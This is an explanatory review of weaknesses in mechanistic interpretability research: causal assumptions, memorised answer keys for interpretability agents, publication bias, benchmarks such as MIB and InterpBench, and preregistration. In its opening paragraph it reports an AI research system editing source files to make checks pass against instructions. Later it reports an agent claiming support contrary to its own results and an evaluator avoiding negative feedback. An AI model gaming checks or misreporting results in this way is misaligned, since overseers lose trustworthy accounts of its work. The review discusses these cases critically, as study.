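When Bai and colleagues gave the system only the written report, without the code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from 89.3% to 84.7% on coherence and from 80.6% to 26.4% on reproducibility. A careful reader can find many contradictions in the text, but they would have to open the code to learn that a metric used 20 examples. The system also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted its access to those files.

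### Unstated assumptions behind causal claims

A paper's code can run without errors and still not support the paper's causal claim. A faithful circuit may be only one of several pathways that can do the task, so a researcher who concludes that the model relies on it is assuming that no parallel pathway does the same job. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call such conditions identification assumptions and audited papers to see whether researchers state them.

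Lin and Liu began with ten papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues, chosen to cover four kinds of interpretability method. A single coder searched the main text of each. None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some of the assumptions, and four stated none. The coder also judged that eight papers fully or partly treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so they say the counts don't estimate how common these practices are.

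Two coders then classified 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section in any of them. But they worked only from abstracts and details such as title, venue and year. An abstract would not normally reveal whether a paper has such a section, so this result adds little to the one from the first ten papers, although Lin and Liu describe it as their robust finding.

The coders often disagreed on questions that required more judgement. They agreed for 57% of papers on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions at least in part, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. Kappa was 0.43 on whether a paper used a score in place of stated assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers did so, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Under the stricter rule, the rate was lowest for activation patching, at two of seven papers. Lin and Liu credit the low rate to earlier work on misleading patching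 results.

Lin and Liu's account of the IOI study is a reason to treat their audit's individual codes with caution. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, although the circuit has 26. They also record no test that could have counted against the claim, but Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test, and its worst-case search did count against the circuit. The audit is therefore better evidence that researchers don't set out their assumptions in one place than that they never test them. Lin and Liu want papers to include a numbered list of assumptions.

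### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers often test an AI agent's interpretability work by checking whether the agent reproduces a published explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components from each of six published circuit analyses, including Greater-Than and IOI in two models, and asked it to explain what each component did.

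It worked on one component at a time, averaging 4.5 rounds per component. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them, such as patching the component, examining where a head attended, or converting the component's output into the words that output favoured. It then grouped components with similar roles. Another model, GPT-5, judged which published description each explanation matched best.

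The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but a simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. Comparing only the final answers gave the agent no credit for designing its own tests and hid two weaknesses in the answer key.

The published labels may be wrong or incomplete. Tigges and colleagues had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160m as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may still fairly describe the head's role in IOI, but an agent that rejected it would lose marks for an explanation that fits the head's wider behaviour better. In a circuit for tracking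 objects in boxes, Haklay and colleagues also found heads that did not consistently do what the original paper described. Four of the researchers had co-written that paper.

The other weakness is that the model may have memorised the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed particular heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Claude did not mention recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original terminology, so a researcher could easily have missed the memorisation.

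To test how much the system relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on IOI fell substantially only once shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture. Shuffling would not have affected an agent working purely from memory, so the system can't have relied on memory alone. But an agent's "rediscovery" of a famous circuit is still weak evidence that the circuit is right. This also makes Bai and colleagues' explanation of the −4.2% case more plausible.

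Haklay and colleagues then tested the published groupings of heads without relying on anyone's descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped pairs of heads in five of the six circuits and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads resemble their own group more than other groups. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings. The published groupings therefore reflect some real structure in all five circuits, although the groups in the coloured-objects circuit, which scored 0.02, are barely distinct.

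### Replications by other researchers

The IOI circuit has passed at least one test by a separate group. Nainani and colleagues tested whether it generalises and found that it still worked on altered prompts that its published algorithm should not be able to solve. They did not repeat the original experiment.

The agent whose circuit retained −4.2% was studying the same behaviour, but it had built a different circuit, so that failure is almost no evidence about the published one. A failed replication is informative only if someone has checked it as carefully as the original.

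It is hard to say how typical the IOI result is. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. Replications, negative results and small corrections often appear in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them and someone may delete them. Lan and colleagues point to Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

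Without such a collection, a count of known replications is a poor guide to how often circuit results can be reproduced. A researcher who quickly confirms a published circuit has little to write a paper about, and one who can't confirm it may reasonably suspect a bug in her own code and drop the attempt.

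## Selective reporting and publication bias

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal used the term "file drawer" for research that nobody publishes, such as a failed replication that a researcher drops. The term originally referred to missing null results, but according to Lishner (2021), psychologists now use it for any bias in published effect sizes that arises because some results are more likely to be published than others.

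Circuit results can go unpublished in four ways. An analyst may score her circuit under several ablations and report only the highest score. She may test whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, then omit the test from the paper if the circuit fails it. If she finds no convincing circuit, she may shelve the project. If she writes up the failure anyway, reviewers may reject it as uninteresting. A careful reader might notice that a published paper lacks an obvious test, but can't tell from the literature that an unpublished study took place.

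Drug trials show how these losses add up, because companies have to register trials in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration. *Can you trust the published literature?* describes a study that used this registry to trace trials of drugs for depression. About half of the trials had negative results. Journals published nearly all the positive trials but only half of the negative ones, which left roughly two positive trials in print for every negative one. The study also counted losses from selective reporting within papers, favourable wording and selective citation.

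Authors may do more of the filtering than editors. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a 2014 study of social-science experiments in which researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of their null results. But *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) notes that authors may withhold results because they expect editors to reject them, which makes the two causes hard to separate. The share of null results that go unreported also varies between fields, so a figure from one field may not hold in another. *Characterizing the File Drawer*, a study of programmes that try to help children through their parents, estimates that researchers wrote up statistically insignificant results on test scores at high rates.

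### How the filters compound

In this invented example, a circuit's true faithfulness is 60%, and results from different specifications are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Only results above 75% get published.

An analyst who chooses one specification in advance has a 7% chance of passing the 75% threshold, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The results that pass average about 79%, so the published figures are about 19 points too high on average, even though none of these analysts cherry-picked.

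If each analyst tries 20 independent specifications and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.933²⁰, or 75%. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) derives the same formula for a researcher who tests a new algorithm on many datasets and reports only one. The table shows what would happen if 100 groups studied the circuit.

| What each group does | Papers published | Average published faithfulness |
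|---|---|---|
| Runs one analysis and publishes it whatever the result | 100 | 60% |
| Runs one analysis and publishes it only if it exceeds 75% | 7 | 79% |
| Runs 20 and publishes the best whatever the result | 100 | 79% |
| Runs 20 and publishes the best only if it exceeds 75% | 75 | 81% |

Either filter alone raises the average to about 79%, and adding the other raises it by only two more points, but the number of papers changes much more. With a publication threshold, readers would see seven papers if each group ran one analysis and 75 if each ran 20. Those 75 papers would all report similar scores, so readers would probably conclude that the finding had replicated very well.

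Leaving out failed tests would make the literature look even better. Suppose 75 of 100 groups publish a paper and the other 25 shelve their projects. Suppose also that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour in 30% of the groups' tests, regardless of their faithfulness scores, and that groups mention this test only when it succeeds. About 22 of the 75 papers would then report a successful test, and none would report a failure.

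An analyst who tries 20 specifications rarely gets 20 independent chances. If the specifications all use the same prompts, for example, a lucky batch raises many of the scores together. The next table assumes that every pair of specifications has the same correlation.

| Correlation between specifications | Expected best of 20 | Chance that the best exceeds 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 41% |
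| 0.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 1 | 60% | 7% |

At a correlation of 0.9, trying 20 specifications still more than doubles the chance of passing but inflates the expected best score by only 6 points. The number of specifications an analyst tried is therefore a poor guide to how much she could have gained.

The illustration also assumes that scores differ between specifications only by chance. If a choice raises the score on every batch of prompts, as one order of averaging does for IOI, an analyst who knows this can get an inflated score in one attempt, and other groups that make the same choice will reproduce it.

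Requiring results on more datasets doesn't necessarily prevent cherry-picking. Komiyama and Maehara consider a researcher whose algorithm is no better than its rival, and who reports only the datasets where it did best. If she tries 40 datasets and reports the top 20, the average apparent improvement will be about 0.8 standard deviations. With 20 datasets, an average of only 0.37 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. This threshold falls as she reports more datasets, because the test assumes that she did not choose them for their results. A circuit paper that covers 20 tasks could have the same problem if the researchers tried 40 and reported the best 20.

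### Selecting against a circuit

Critics can also report selectively. If a circuit has a true faithfulness of 85%, with the same spread of 10 points, a critic who reports the worst of 20 independent specifications can expect a score of 66%. An enthusiast who reports the best of 20 for the circuit with a true faithfulness of 60% can expect 79%, so the weaker circuit would look better than the stronger one.

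Komiyama and Maehara compared two standard classification methods on 66 real datasets. Gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression on most of them, but reporting only selected datasets could make logistic regression look better. They propose that an inspector draw fresh datasets without looking at the results, then test whether the average result on those datasets differs from the reported average. An inspector could check a critic's claim in the same way.

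A critic of the IOI circuit would have many results to choose from, and could make the circuit look weak by reporting only the ablations that lower its score. Miller and colleagues also reported ablations that raise it, which is a good reason to trust their account.

The same caution applies to criticism of the whole field. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reviews a list of interpretability methods and concludes that "none have stood the test of time". Each criticism may be fair, but the list can't be used to estimate a failure rate unless the author chose the methods without knowing how they had turned out. Published retests may also over-represent failures, since researchers have little to write about when they confirm a result.

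### Has anyone measured it in interpretability?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of publication bias in mechanistic interpretability. Lan and colleagues list cherry-picking as a pitfall and argue that researchers have little incentive to publish negative results, but they don't measure how often results go unreported.

The usual methods for detecting publication bias are difficult to apply to circuit research. The field has no equivalent of the drug registry, so there is no list of projects to compare with the published papers. Meta-analysts in other fields often use a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some are missing. Funnel plots can also be inconclusive, as in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated analysis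 of experiments on collaboration between people and AI. For one of its two main outcomes, a test found no significant asymmetry. For the other, smaller experiments reported larger effects, but a second method estimated that no experiments were missing.

Circuit papers often lack the standard errors that a funnel plot needs. Uri Simonsohn also objects on the blog Data Colada that the plot assumes a study's size is unrelated to the true effect. This assumption could easily fail for circuits. Researchers might use fewer prompts with a large model because each run takes more compute, and the circuit might also be less faithful because the model is more complicated. Simonsohn adds that nobody publishes every null finding, so it is more useful to ask how much publication bias changes the conclusions than whether it exists.

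*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to avoid unnecessary computation in AI systems, checks for publication bias without using effect sizes. It compares the share of papers in named journals and conferences that report an improvement with the share among preprints, after adjusting for year and scale. Someone could do this for circuit papers with fairly little effort, but it would detect only selection by reviewers and editors, since anyone who posts a preprint has already decided that the result is worth writing up.

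A catalogue of findings would make such counts easier. *Modelpedia* (2026) extracted findings about AI models from papers at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Most of these findings rested on one dataset and one model. But such a catalogue can't show whether the researchers tried other models and left out the results.

### Evidence from nearby fields

Lee cites a 2021 study of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The gap is too large to dismiss, though some of it may arise because researchers might choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

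The closest evidence in machine learning concerns partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity change over space and time. Standard solvers can be slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that tried this on fluid-related equations and that compared the network's speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that the network was faster, 4 that it was slower, and 2 that the results were similar or mixed.

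McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 claims that a neural network beat a standard solver (79%) used a weak baseline. Some articles compared a rough answer from the network with a much more accurate one from the solver, although the solver would also have been faster at lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results against stronger baselines, the standard solver beat the network in seven. One network went from 24 times faster than the solver to 10 times slower.

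Weak baselines inflate published results, but they don't show that other results are missing. To look for evidence of missing results, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of articles and found 232 whose abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. This suggests that negative results are missing, but the same pattern could also appear if researchers kept improving a method until it worked and then wrote one honest paper about it.

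McGreivy and Hakim found stronger evidence in a natural experiment. They took 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that researchers in the area generally know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts compared the method with a standard solver on speed or compute, and only 7 of the articles did so anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 made the comparison in the abstract. Researchers therefore seem to report speed mainly when it favours them. The two groups may differ in other ways, since some users of the slower method may care about problems where speed matters less. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof. Lee puts it more firmly, writing that they concluded researchers almost never publish the failures.

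Circuit researchers work under similar incentives and submit to many of the same conferences, so they may well omit unfavourable comparisons too. The 79% figure doesn't apply to their work, because most circuit papers don't claim to beat an established competitor. Their nearest equivalent to a weak baseline is a random circuit, which even a poor circuit can outperform.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, studied published attempts to diagnose brain disorders with machine learning. Accuracy tended to fall as datasets grew, although more data should normally help. Selective publication could produce this pattern. If a classifier's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 9 points in a test on 25 people and about 1 point in a test on 2,500. When only high scores get published, small studies can therefore overstate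 accuracy much more. Overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its data that don't recur elsewhere, can produce the same pattern.

Saidi and colleagues modelled both overfitting and publication bias. They assumed that true accuracy rises towards a ceiling as the amount of data grows, that overfitting adds a bias that shrinks with more data, and that teams publish only scores above some threshold. They then estimated the ceiling from the published scores and compared it with the results of large studies published later. They made three such comparisons, all for diagnosis from brain scans.

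| Disorder | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The results of the first two large studies fell within the intervals, but the autism study's result fell well below its interval, so the correction may not have removed all the optimism in that case. Saidi and colleagues also inferred the publication threshold from the pattern of scores, without observing any unpublished studies.

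This comparison is weaker than the one with differential equations. Patients are expensive to recruit, while circuit researchers can generate thousands of prompts, so small samples should be less of a problem. Choosing among specifications doesn't depend on the number of prompts in the same way, so a plot of published faithfulness against sample size could show no sign of bias even if every paper had reported its best specification.

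### Negative results the field has published

Interpretability researchers do publish negative results, sometimes about their own work. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much effort developing, did worse than linear probes, a simpler method, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team gave its research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described the team's wider change of strategy, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress on practical tasks.

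The field does not appear to suppress unfavourable results systematically. Much of the evidence that circuits are fragile comes from published criticism, including the tests on which the IOI circuit did badly. Lindsey and colleagues also reported a rough success rate for their own attribution graphs.

These results had an audience from the start, though, because they came from a prominent team or concerned a famous circuit or a popular method. The more ordinary failure, in which someone looks for a circuit for a new task and finds nothing convincing, is much harder to find in print. It is also hard to interpret, because the task may have no compact circuit, the method may have missed it, or the code may have a bug. Telling these explanations apart would take a lot of extra work, and few people might want to read the resulting paper.

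Informal outlets make such results easier to share. Lan and colleagues point to forums such as LessWrong, where researchers discuss and criticise interpretability work, and to ARBOR, an open project on reasoning models whose participants post research questions and partial results. Workshops usually accept shorter and more preliminary papers than the main conferences, and natural language processing has had one for negative results since 2020. But Lan and colleagues argue that checking small parts of other people's papers still brings little prestige compared with publishing something new. These outlets probably reduce the number of results that go unreported, but nobody knows by how much.

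### AI systems that learn from the published record

AI research systems, often called AI scientists, read papers, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that they will inherit and amplify the bias of a literature that reports too few failures. Such a system may retrieve mostly papers with positive results, summarise them too confidently, and pass the summary to an automated reviewer that rewards confident claims. If its papers enter the literature, later systems will learn from them.

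Chauhan measures the starting bias with a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

The estimate for psychology is 0.92 − 0.36, or 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project that tried to replicate 100 studies. The calculation therefore counts every failed replication as a false hypothesis, although some true effects also fail to replicate. Chauhan then multiplies assumed biases of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review, and concludes that the pipeline could amplify the distortion 2.18 times. The multipliers are loosely based on related studies, and Chauhan acknowledges that nobody has measured them in a working AI scientist. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't show a system correcting the bias.

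Lee makes a similar argument but says it has not been tested empirically. Lee proposes giving language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. If the models have inherited the literature's bias, they should overestimate the chances of success for the trials that failed.

The best available evidence comes from medicine. In *When More Evidence Hurts*, Sun and Guo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet on 140 questions about treatments from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials. The reviews had found a benefit for 70 of the questions and no effect for the other 70. Answering from memory, the model was right on 64 of the beneficial treatments but only 30 of the ineffective ones. Giving it ten abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised its score on the beneficial treatments to 67 but lowered its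 score on the ineffective ones to 22.

Sun and Guo use a simple model to show how reading more papers can make a system less accurate. Suppose 60% of the papers on an ineffective treatment report a benefit, and the system accepts the majority's conclusion. It will be wrong 60% of the time after reading one paper and about 80% of the time after reading 20, because the majority in a larger sample is more likely to match the majority in the biased literature. This happens only if most papers on ineffective treatments report a benefit. If only 40% did, reading more would help, even though the literature would still contain many false positives.

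They also tested a search agent that builds a map of causal claims from abstracts. It recognised 33 of the 70 ineffective treatments with up to 3 rounds of searching, 35 with up to 5 and 28 with up to 20. The number fell overall, as predicted, but only by a few questions and not steadily.

Sun and Guo attribute the errors to publication bias, but one of their comparisons suggests that the system's design matters at least as much. A version of the agent that searched only once made the opposite error, recognising 69 of the 70 ineffective treatments but only 11 of the 70 beneficial ones. When they rebuilt a single-search agent on another language model, it recognised only 12 of the ineffective treatments. Publication bias can't explain the gap between 69 and 12, since both agents drew on the same literature. To isolate the cause, Lee suggests testing whether language models are more over-optimistic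 in medical fields where the published record is more biased.

The evidence from interpretability is even more limited. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent that claimed support for the IOI circuit, contrary to its own results, was repeating the published finding, but this was only one project. They also noticed that their evaluator, Claude Code, tended to avoid giving negative feedback. This could let weak results pass an automated review, but it may come from training the model to be agreeable to users rather than from the scientific literature.

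Researchers could test for inherited bias more cleanly by asking an agent to find the IOI circuit in an untrained copy of GPT-2 small. The agent should report that the network can't do the task. If it reported name mover heads instead, it would have got them from the literature.

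## What standards could fix

Researchers have proposed benchmarks, common software, reporting rules, preregistration and public review to make circuit results more trustworthy. Each would help with only some of the problems. For example, a benchmark can show that a discovery method is poor, but not that an analyst ran a good method 20 times and published only the best run.

### Benchmarks and planted circuits

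Mueller and colleagues built MIB so developers would test discovery methods on the same models and tasks. Its two scores, CPR and CMD, cover ten circuit sizes. Therefore, a developer can't claim to beat a rival by choosing a convenient task, output measure or circuit size.

Developers can still tune their methods to the score. Suppose method A's circuits miss perfect faithfulness by 0.1 on average when they contain less than 10% of the network, and by 0.05 when they contain more. Method B's circuits miss by 0.5 below 10% and are perfect above it. CMD is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, so lower is better. A's CMD is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.055, while B's is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. B therefore scores better, even though A is the better choice for finding a small circuit. Publishing the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size would show this difference,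 and withholding some tasks until developers had submitted their methods would make tuning harder.

A leaderboard's rankings also depend on the ablation its organisers chose. Seth and colleagues, citing Miller and colleagues, warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. If a method leads under only one ablation, readers need to know which one.

CPR and CMD can't measure whether a method found the right edges, because nobody knows the correct circuit in a model that learned a task by itself. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues created InterpBench (2024), a set of small transformers whose correct circuits are known. They write the intended algorithm as steps and assign each step to particular components. During training, they copy those components' activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and adjust the network until its answer changes as the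 algorithm's would. For example, if a step records which name occurs twice, copying it from a prompt that repeats "Mary" into one that repeats "John" should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". They also copy the activations of components with no assigned step, and penalise the network if its answer changes.

With a planted circuit, an analyst can count missing edges and wrong edges separately. If the true circuit has 50 edges and a method returns 60, of which 40 are correct, the method has missed 10 edges and added 20 wrong ones. A faithfulness score would combine these errors, and might not reflect the 20 wrong edges at all if they did not worsen the circuit's output.

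The main weakness of planted circuits is that they may not resemble learned ones. InterpBench's training discourages components outside the planted circuit from contributing to the task, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, and other heads that make the right answer less likely. A method could recover every planted circuit and still choose arbitrarily between redundant edges in a real model. Letting a network learn the task freely would be more realistic, but researchers wouldn't know the correct circuit. They could reduce the gap by planting two redundant pathways and checking whether a method reports both.

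The planted answer also depends on the ablation. The training copies activations between prompts, so it directly enforces the right response to resample ablation but not to zero ablation. This difference can matter, as it did for the edge that carried position in Miller and colleagues' compiled model. A method that fails on a planted circuit under the matching ablation has a clear problem, but success is weaker evidence because planted circuits are probably easier than learned ones.

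### Common software

CircuitKIT is meant to make circuit discovery methods easier to compare. According to Seth and colleagues, researchers usually release each method in its own repository, with its own file format and fixed choice of ablation. Anyone who wants to compare two methods has to write code to join them, and may change a setting without realising it. CircuitKIT puts 13 discovery algorithms behind one interface and stores their results in a common record of the task, model, algorithm, settings and each component's score. Another researcher can load the record and apply a different test to the same circuit.

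CircuitKIT also makes new tasks easier to study. Most discovery methods need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, which researchers usually write by hand, and Seth and colleagues blame this for keeping the field on a few familiar tasks. CircuitKIT can build the pairs from a spreadsheet of questions and answers with a template, and it includes two methods that need only clean prompts. Researchers should then be less tempted to choose IOI just because its prompts already exist. The template still determines what a corrupted prompt leaves unchanged, though, so the analyst has to check it.

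Shared software can spread mistakes. If most researchers use CircuitKIT's recommended method, EAP-IG, their circuits may agree because they all contain that method's errors. A bug would have the same effect, and published tools have bugs. In the library that Mahale used, one of the seven discovery objectives crashed on the library's own standard task. Seth and colleagues tested six of their algorithms on four model families and label them stable. They have checked the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2, so the results of those seven on other tasks need more caution.

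The common record is also limited because it stores scores for whole components or individual neurons, while many of the disagreements between circuits concern edges. Two circuits can contain the same 20 heads but connect them differently. This may partly explain why Seth and colleagues describe EAP and its variants as highly stable under resampling, whereas Méloux and colleagues found a mean overlap of only 0.561.

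A saved record describes only one run, so an analyst who did 20 could supply a perfect record of the best one and omit the rest. The software could help by automatically logging every run, including those that crashed or produced no usable circuit, and adding the total number of runs to the record. The analyst could still delete the log, but she would have to do so deliberately.

### Reporting stability

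Méloux and colleagues want researchers to routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes. They used 100 resampled datasets in their experiments, which is a sensible number. If an edge appears in half of all possible resamples, 100 resamples estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With ten, the error would be 16 points, too large to distinguish a fairly reliable edge from an unreliable one.

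Resampling the prompts need not take much computing time for EAP and its variants. An analyst can score each prompt once, store the scores, and average a different selection of them for each resample. For 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small, she would store about 32 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. ACDC would take longer because its decision about one edge affects later ones, so she would have to repeat the whole search for each resample.

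A standard could also require a minimum mean overlap between circuits, such as 0.8. At that level, two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges. In Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap, only one of the eight combinations of model and task would have passed, and its circuit had a single edge. With newly generated datasets, four would have passed, including subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, where the circuit's output differed from the full model's on 77% of prompts.

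An overlap threshold is also easy to meet by keeping more edges. Two random circuits that each contain 89% of the network's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.8. A minimum overlap would therefore make sense only alongside a performance requirement and a circuit size that the analyst had fixed in advance. Publishing the share of resamples that contain each edge would be more useful, because readers could see whether the claim depends on edges that appear in few resamples.

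Resampling does not help with an analytic choice that shifts the results of every batch in the same direction. If a corruption leaves the cue in a prompt unchanged, the circuit will omit the component that reads the cue in all 100 resamples, and the frequency table will make the omission look very reliable.

### Disclosing causal assumptions

Lin and Liu propose a rule aimed at these systematic errors. They want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

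- State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy for identifying the cause.
- List the assumptions that the strategy needs.
- Test at least one of the main assumptions.
- Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They list three assumptions for activation patching. The chosen components must account for all causal pathways, patching must not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the output measure must reflect the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

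The second of these fails for the IOI circuit, because backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues reported this prominently, so Lin and Liu's rule wasn't needed to reveal it. But the rule would have required them to state what follows from it, such as "these heads move the name in the intact model, but the model can do without them". A reader who remembers only the 87% would probably assume that removing the circuit's output heads destroys the behaviour.

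The rule comes from econometrics, where authors normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this practice has not ended disputes there. But it has given critics a specific assumption to challenge, which is better than arguing about whether a score of 87% is high enough.

Authors could comply with little risk, though. The rule requires testing only one main assumption, so an author who suspects a parallel pathway could instead test the output measure by recomputing her score with KL divergence. She might also paste the same list of assumptions into every paper. Reviewers would have to ask for a test of the assumption most likely to fail, and they would need to know the field well to identify it. A numbered list would at least help them find the assumptions, which Lin and Liu's coders often couldn't agree on.

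### A reporting table for one study

Most of these rules could fit on one page. The entries in this table come from an invented study of IOI in GPT-2 small.

| Item | Example entry | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | These 200 edges carry most of the model's preference for the right name, in logits | A claim about one score worded as a claim about the whole behaviour |
| Tasks tried | Three; no usable circuit for the other two | A tidy circuit selected from several attempts |
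| Prompts | 1,000 for discovery and 1,000 new ones for testing, from 15 templates; 40 removed because the model got them wrong | A score computed on the prompts that guided the choices, or a circuit that describes only successes |
| Output measure | Logit difference, chosen beforehand; probability and KL divergence also reported | A component that matters on only one measure |
| Ablation | Edges outside the circuit take activations from a prompt with a third name in place of the second "John"; all positions | Information that the corruption leaves in place, or a test that keeps rejected edges |
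| Average and spread | Ratio of means 88%, mean of ratios 121%; middle half of prompts 60–150% | An average match that hides poor matches on individual prompts |
| Size | Smallest circuit above 85%, a limit set beforehand; results shown from 50 to 2,000 edges | A size at which the score happens to look good |
| Resampling | 100 resamples, mean overlap 0.71; 140 edges in at least 90% of them | An edge that depends on a lucky batch |
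| Baselines | Random circuits 3%; same circuit with 20 edges swapped for the next in rank 84% | A high score that many similar circuits would also get |
| Causal assumptions | No backup pathway: tested, fails for the name movers | A claim that the circuit is the only route |
| Specifications run | 24, all in the appendix; 17 reach 85% | The best of 24 results presented as the only one |

The baseline entries show why the form needs more than one comparison. A score of 88% looks excellent next to 3%, but swapping 20 edges lowers it by only 4 points. So the study would have good evidence for the general area of the network but much weaker evidence for those 20 edges.

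Software could fill in many of the entries from the code. That would catch discrepancies like the one in Bai and colleagues' audit, where an agent computed a metric on 20 examples and didn't say so. But outsiders can't easily check how many tasks the analyst tried or how many specifications she ran, so readers have to trust her unless she recorded her plans before she began.

### Preregistration

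Preregistration puts an analyst's plans on record before she runs the study. Mahale preregistered his multiverse analysis and logged later changes in an append-only file, noting whether he made each one before or after seeing the result it affected.

Preregistration is easy to fake in circuit discovery. A drug company can't see a trial's results before it recruits patients, but GPT-2 small is public and an analyst can generate IOI prompts in seconds. She could run the whole study privately, register the version that worked as her plan, and then run it again for publication. The timestamp would show only that she registered the plan before the published run.

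It would be safer for another group to write new prompt templates after a researcher registers her prediction, since new prompts from the old templates would probably give her the same answer again. If the model is small enough, the group could also train a new copy from a different random starting point. Her prediction would then be about templates or a model she couldn't have tested.

Preregistration also suits some studies better than others. A researcher looking at a behaviour for the first time can't usefully plan each step, and Mahale himself ran a small trial before he locked his plan. She can explore freely on some templates, register what she expects to find on the others, and report both stages. This wouldn't oblige her to publish a disappointing result, but a Registered Report more or less would, because the journal accepts it before the results are known.

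### Mahale's acceptance rule

A published multiverse gives readers a spread of results, and they may then wonder how much spread is too much. Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim about a circuit is reliable enough to file with a regulator:

π* ≥ 1 − α

Here π* is the share of specifications that lead to the most common claim, and the tolerance α is the largest share that may lead to other claims. At a tolerance of 0.20, at least 80% of specifications have to agree. Stricter tolerances of 0.10 and 0.05 require at least 90% and 95%.

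In Mahale's study, 3,107 of the 7,561 specifications that produced a circuit (41.1%) led to the most common claim. To pass at a tolerance of 0.20, the claim needed 6,049. It would pass only if the regulator allowed 59% of specifications to lead to a different claim.

Even 80% is not a demanding standard. If 80% of specifications support one claim and 20% support a single alternative, two analysts who each pick a specification at random will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the other 20% each support a different claim, they will disagree about 36% of the time. A regulator who wanted two analysts to agree 90% of the time would need a tolerance of about 0.05.

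An analyst could also pass by making her claim vaguer. For example, every specification supports the statement that the model uses some of its attention heads and MLPs. Mahale guarded against this by having a fixed program word the claims. He tested three levels of detail for each of two audiences, the person overseeing an AI system and a person affected by its decision. All six versions failed, including one with only two possible claims, where 72.9% of specifications supported the more common claim.

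The result also depends on which specifications count. If the 8,279 that found no acceptable circuit counted as failing to support the most common claim, the share supporting it would fall to 19.6%. But 2,492 of the specifications Mahale kept gave ten-edge circuits that did little better than guessing. The claim describes a large circuit, so none of these should support it, and removing them would raise the share to about 61%. The claim fails in every case, but it would seem much closer to passing at 61% than at 19.6%.

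### Who decides which specifications are defensible

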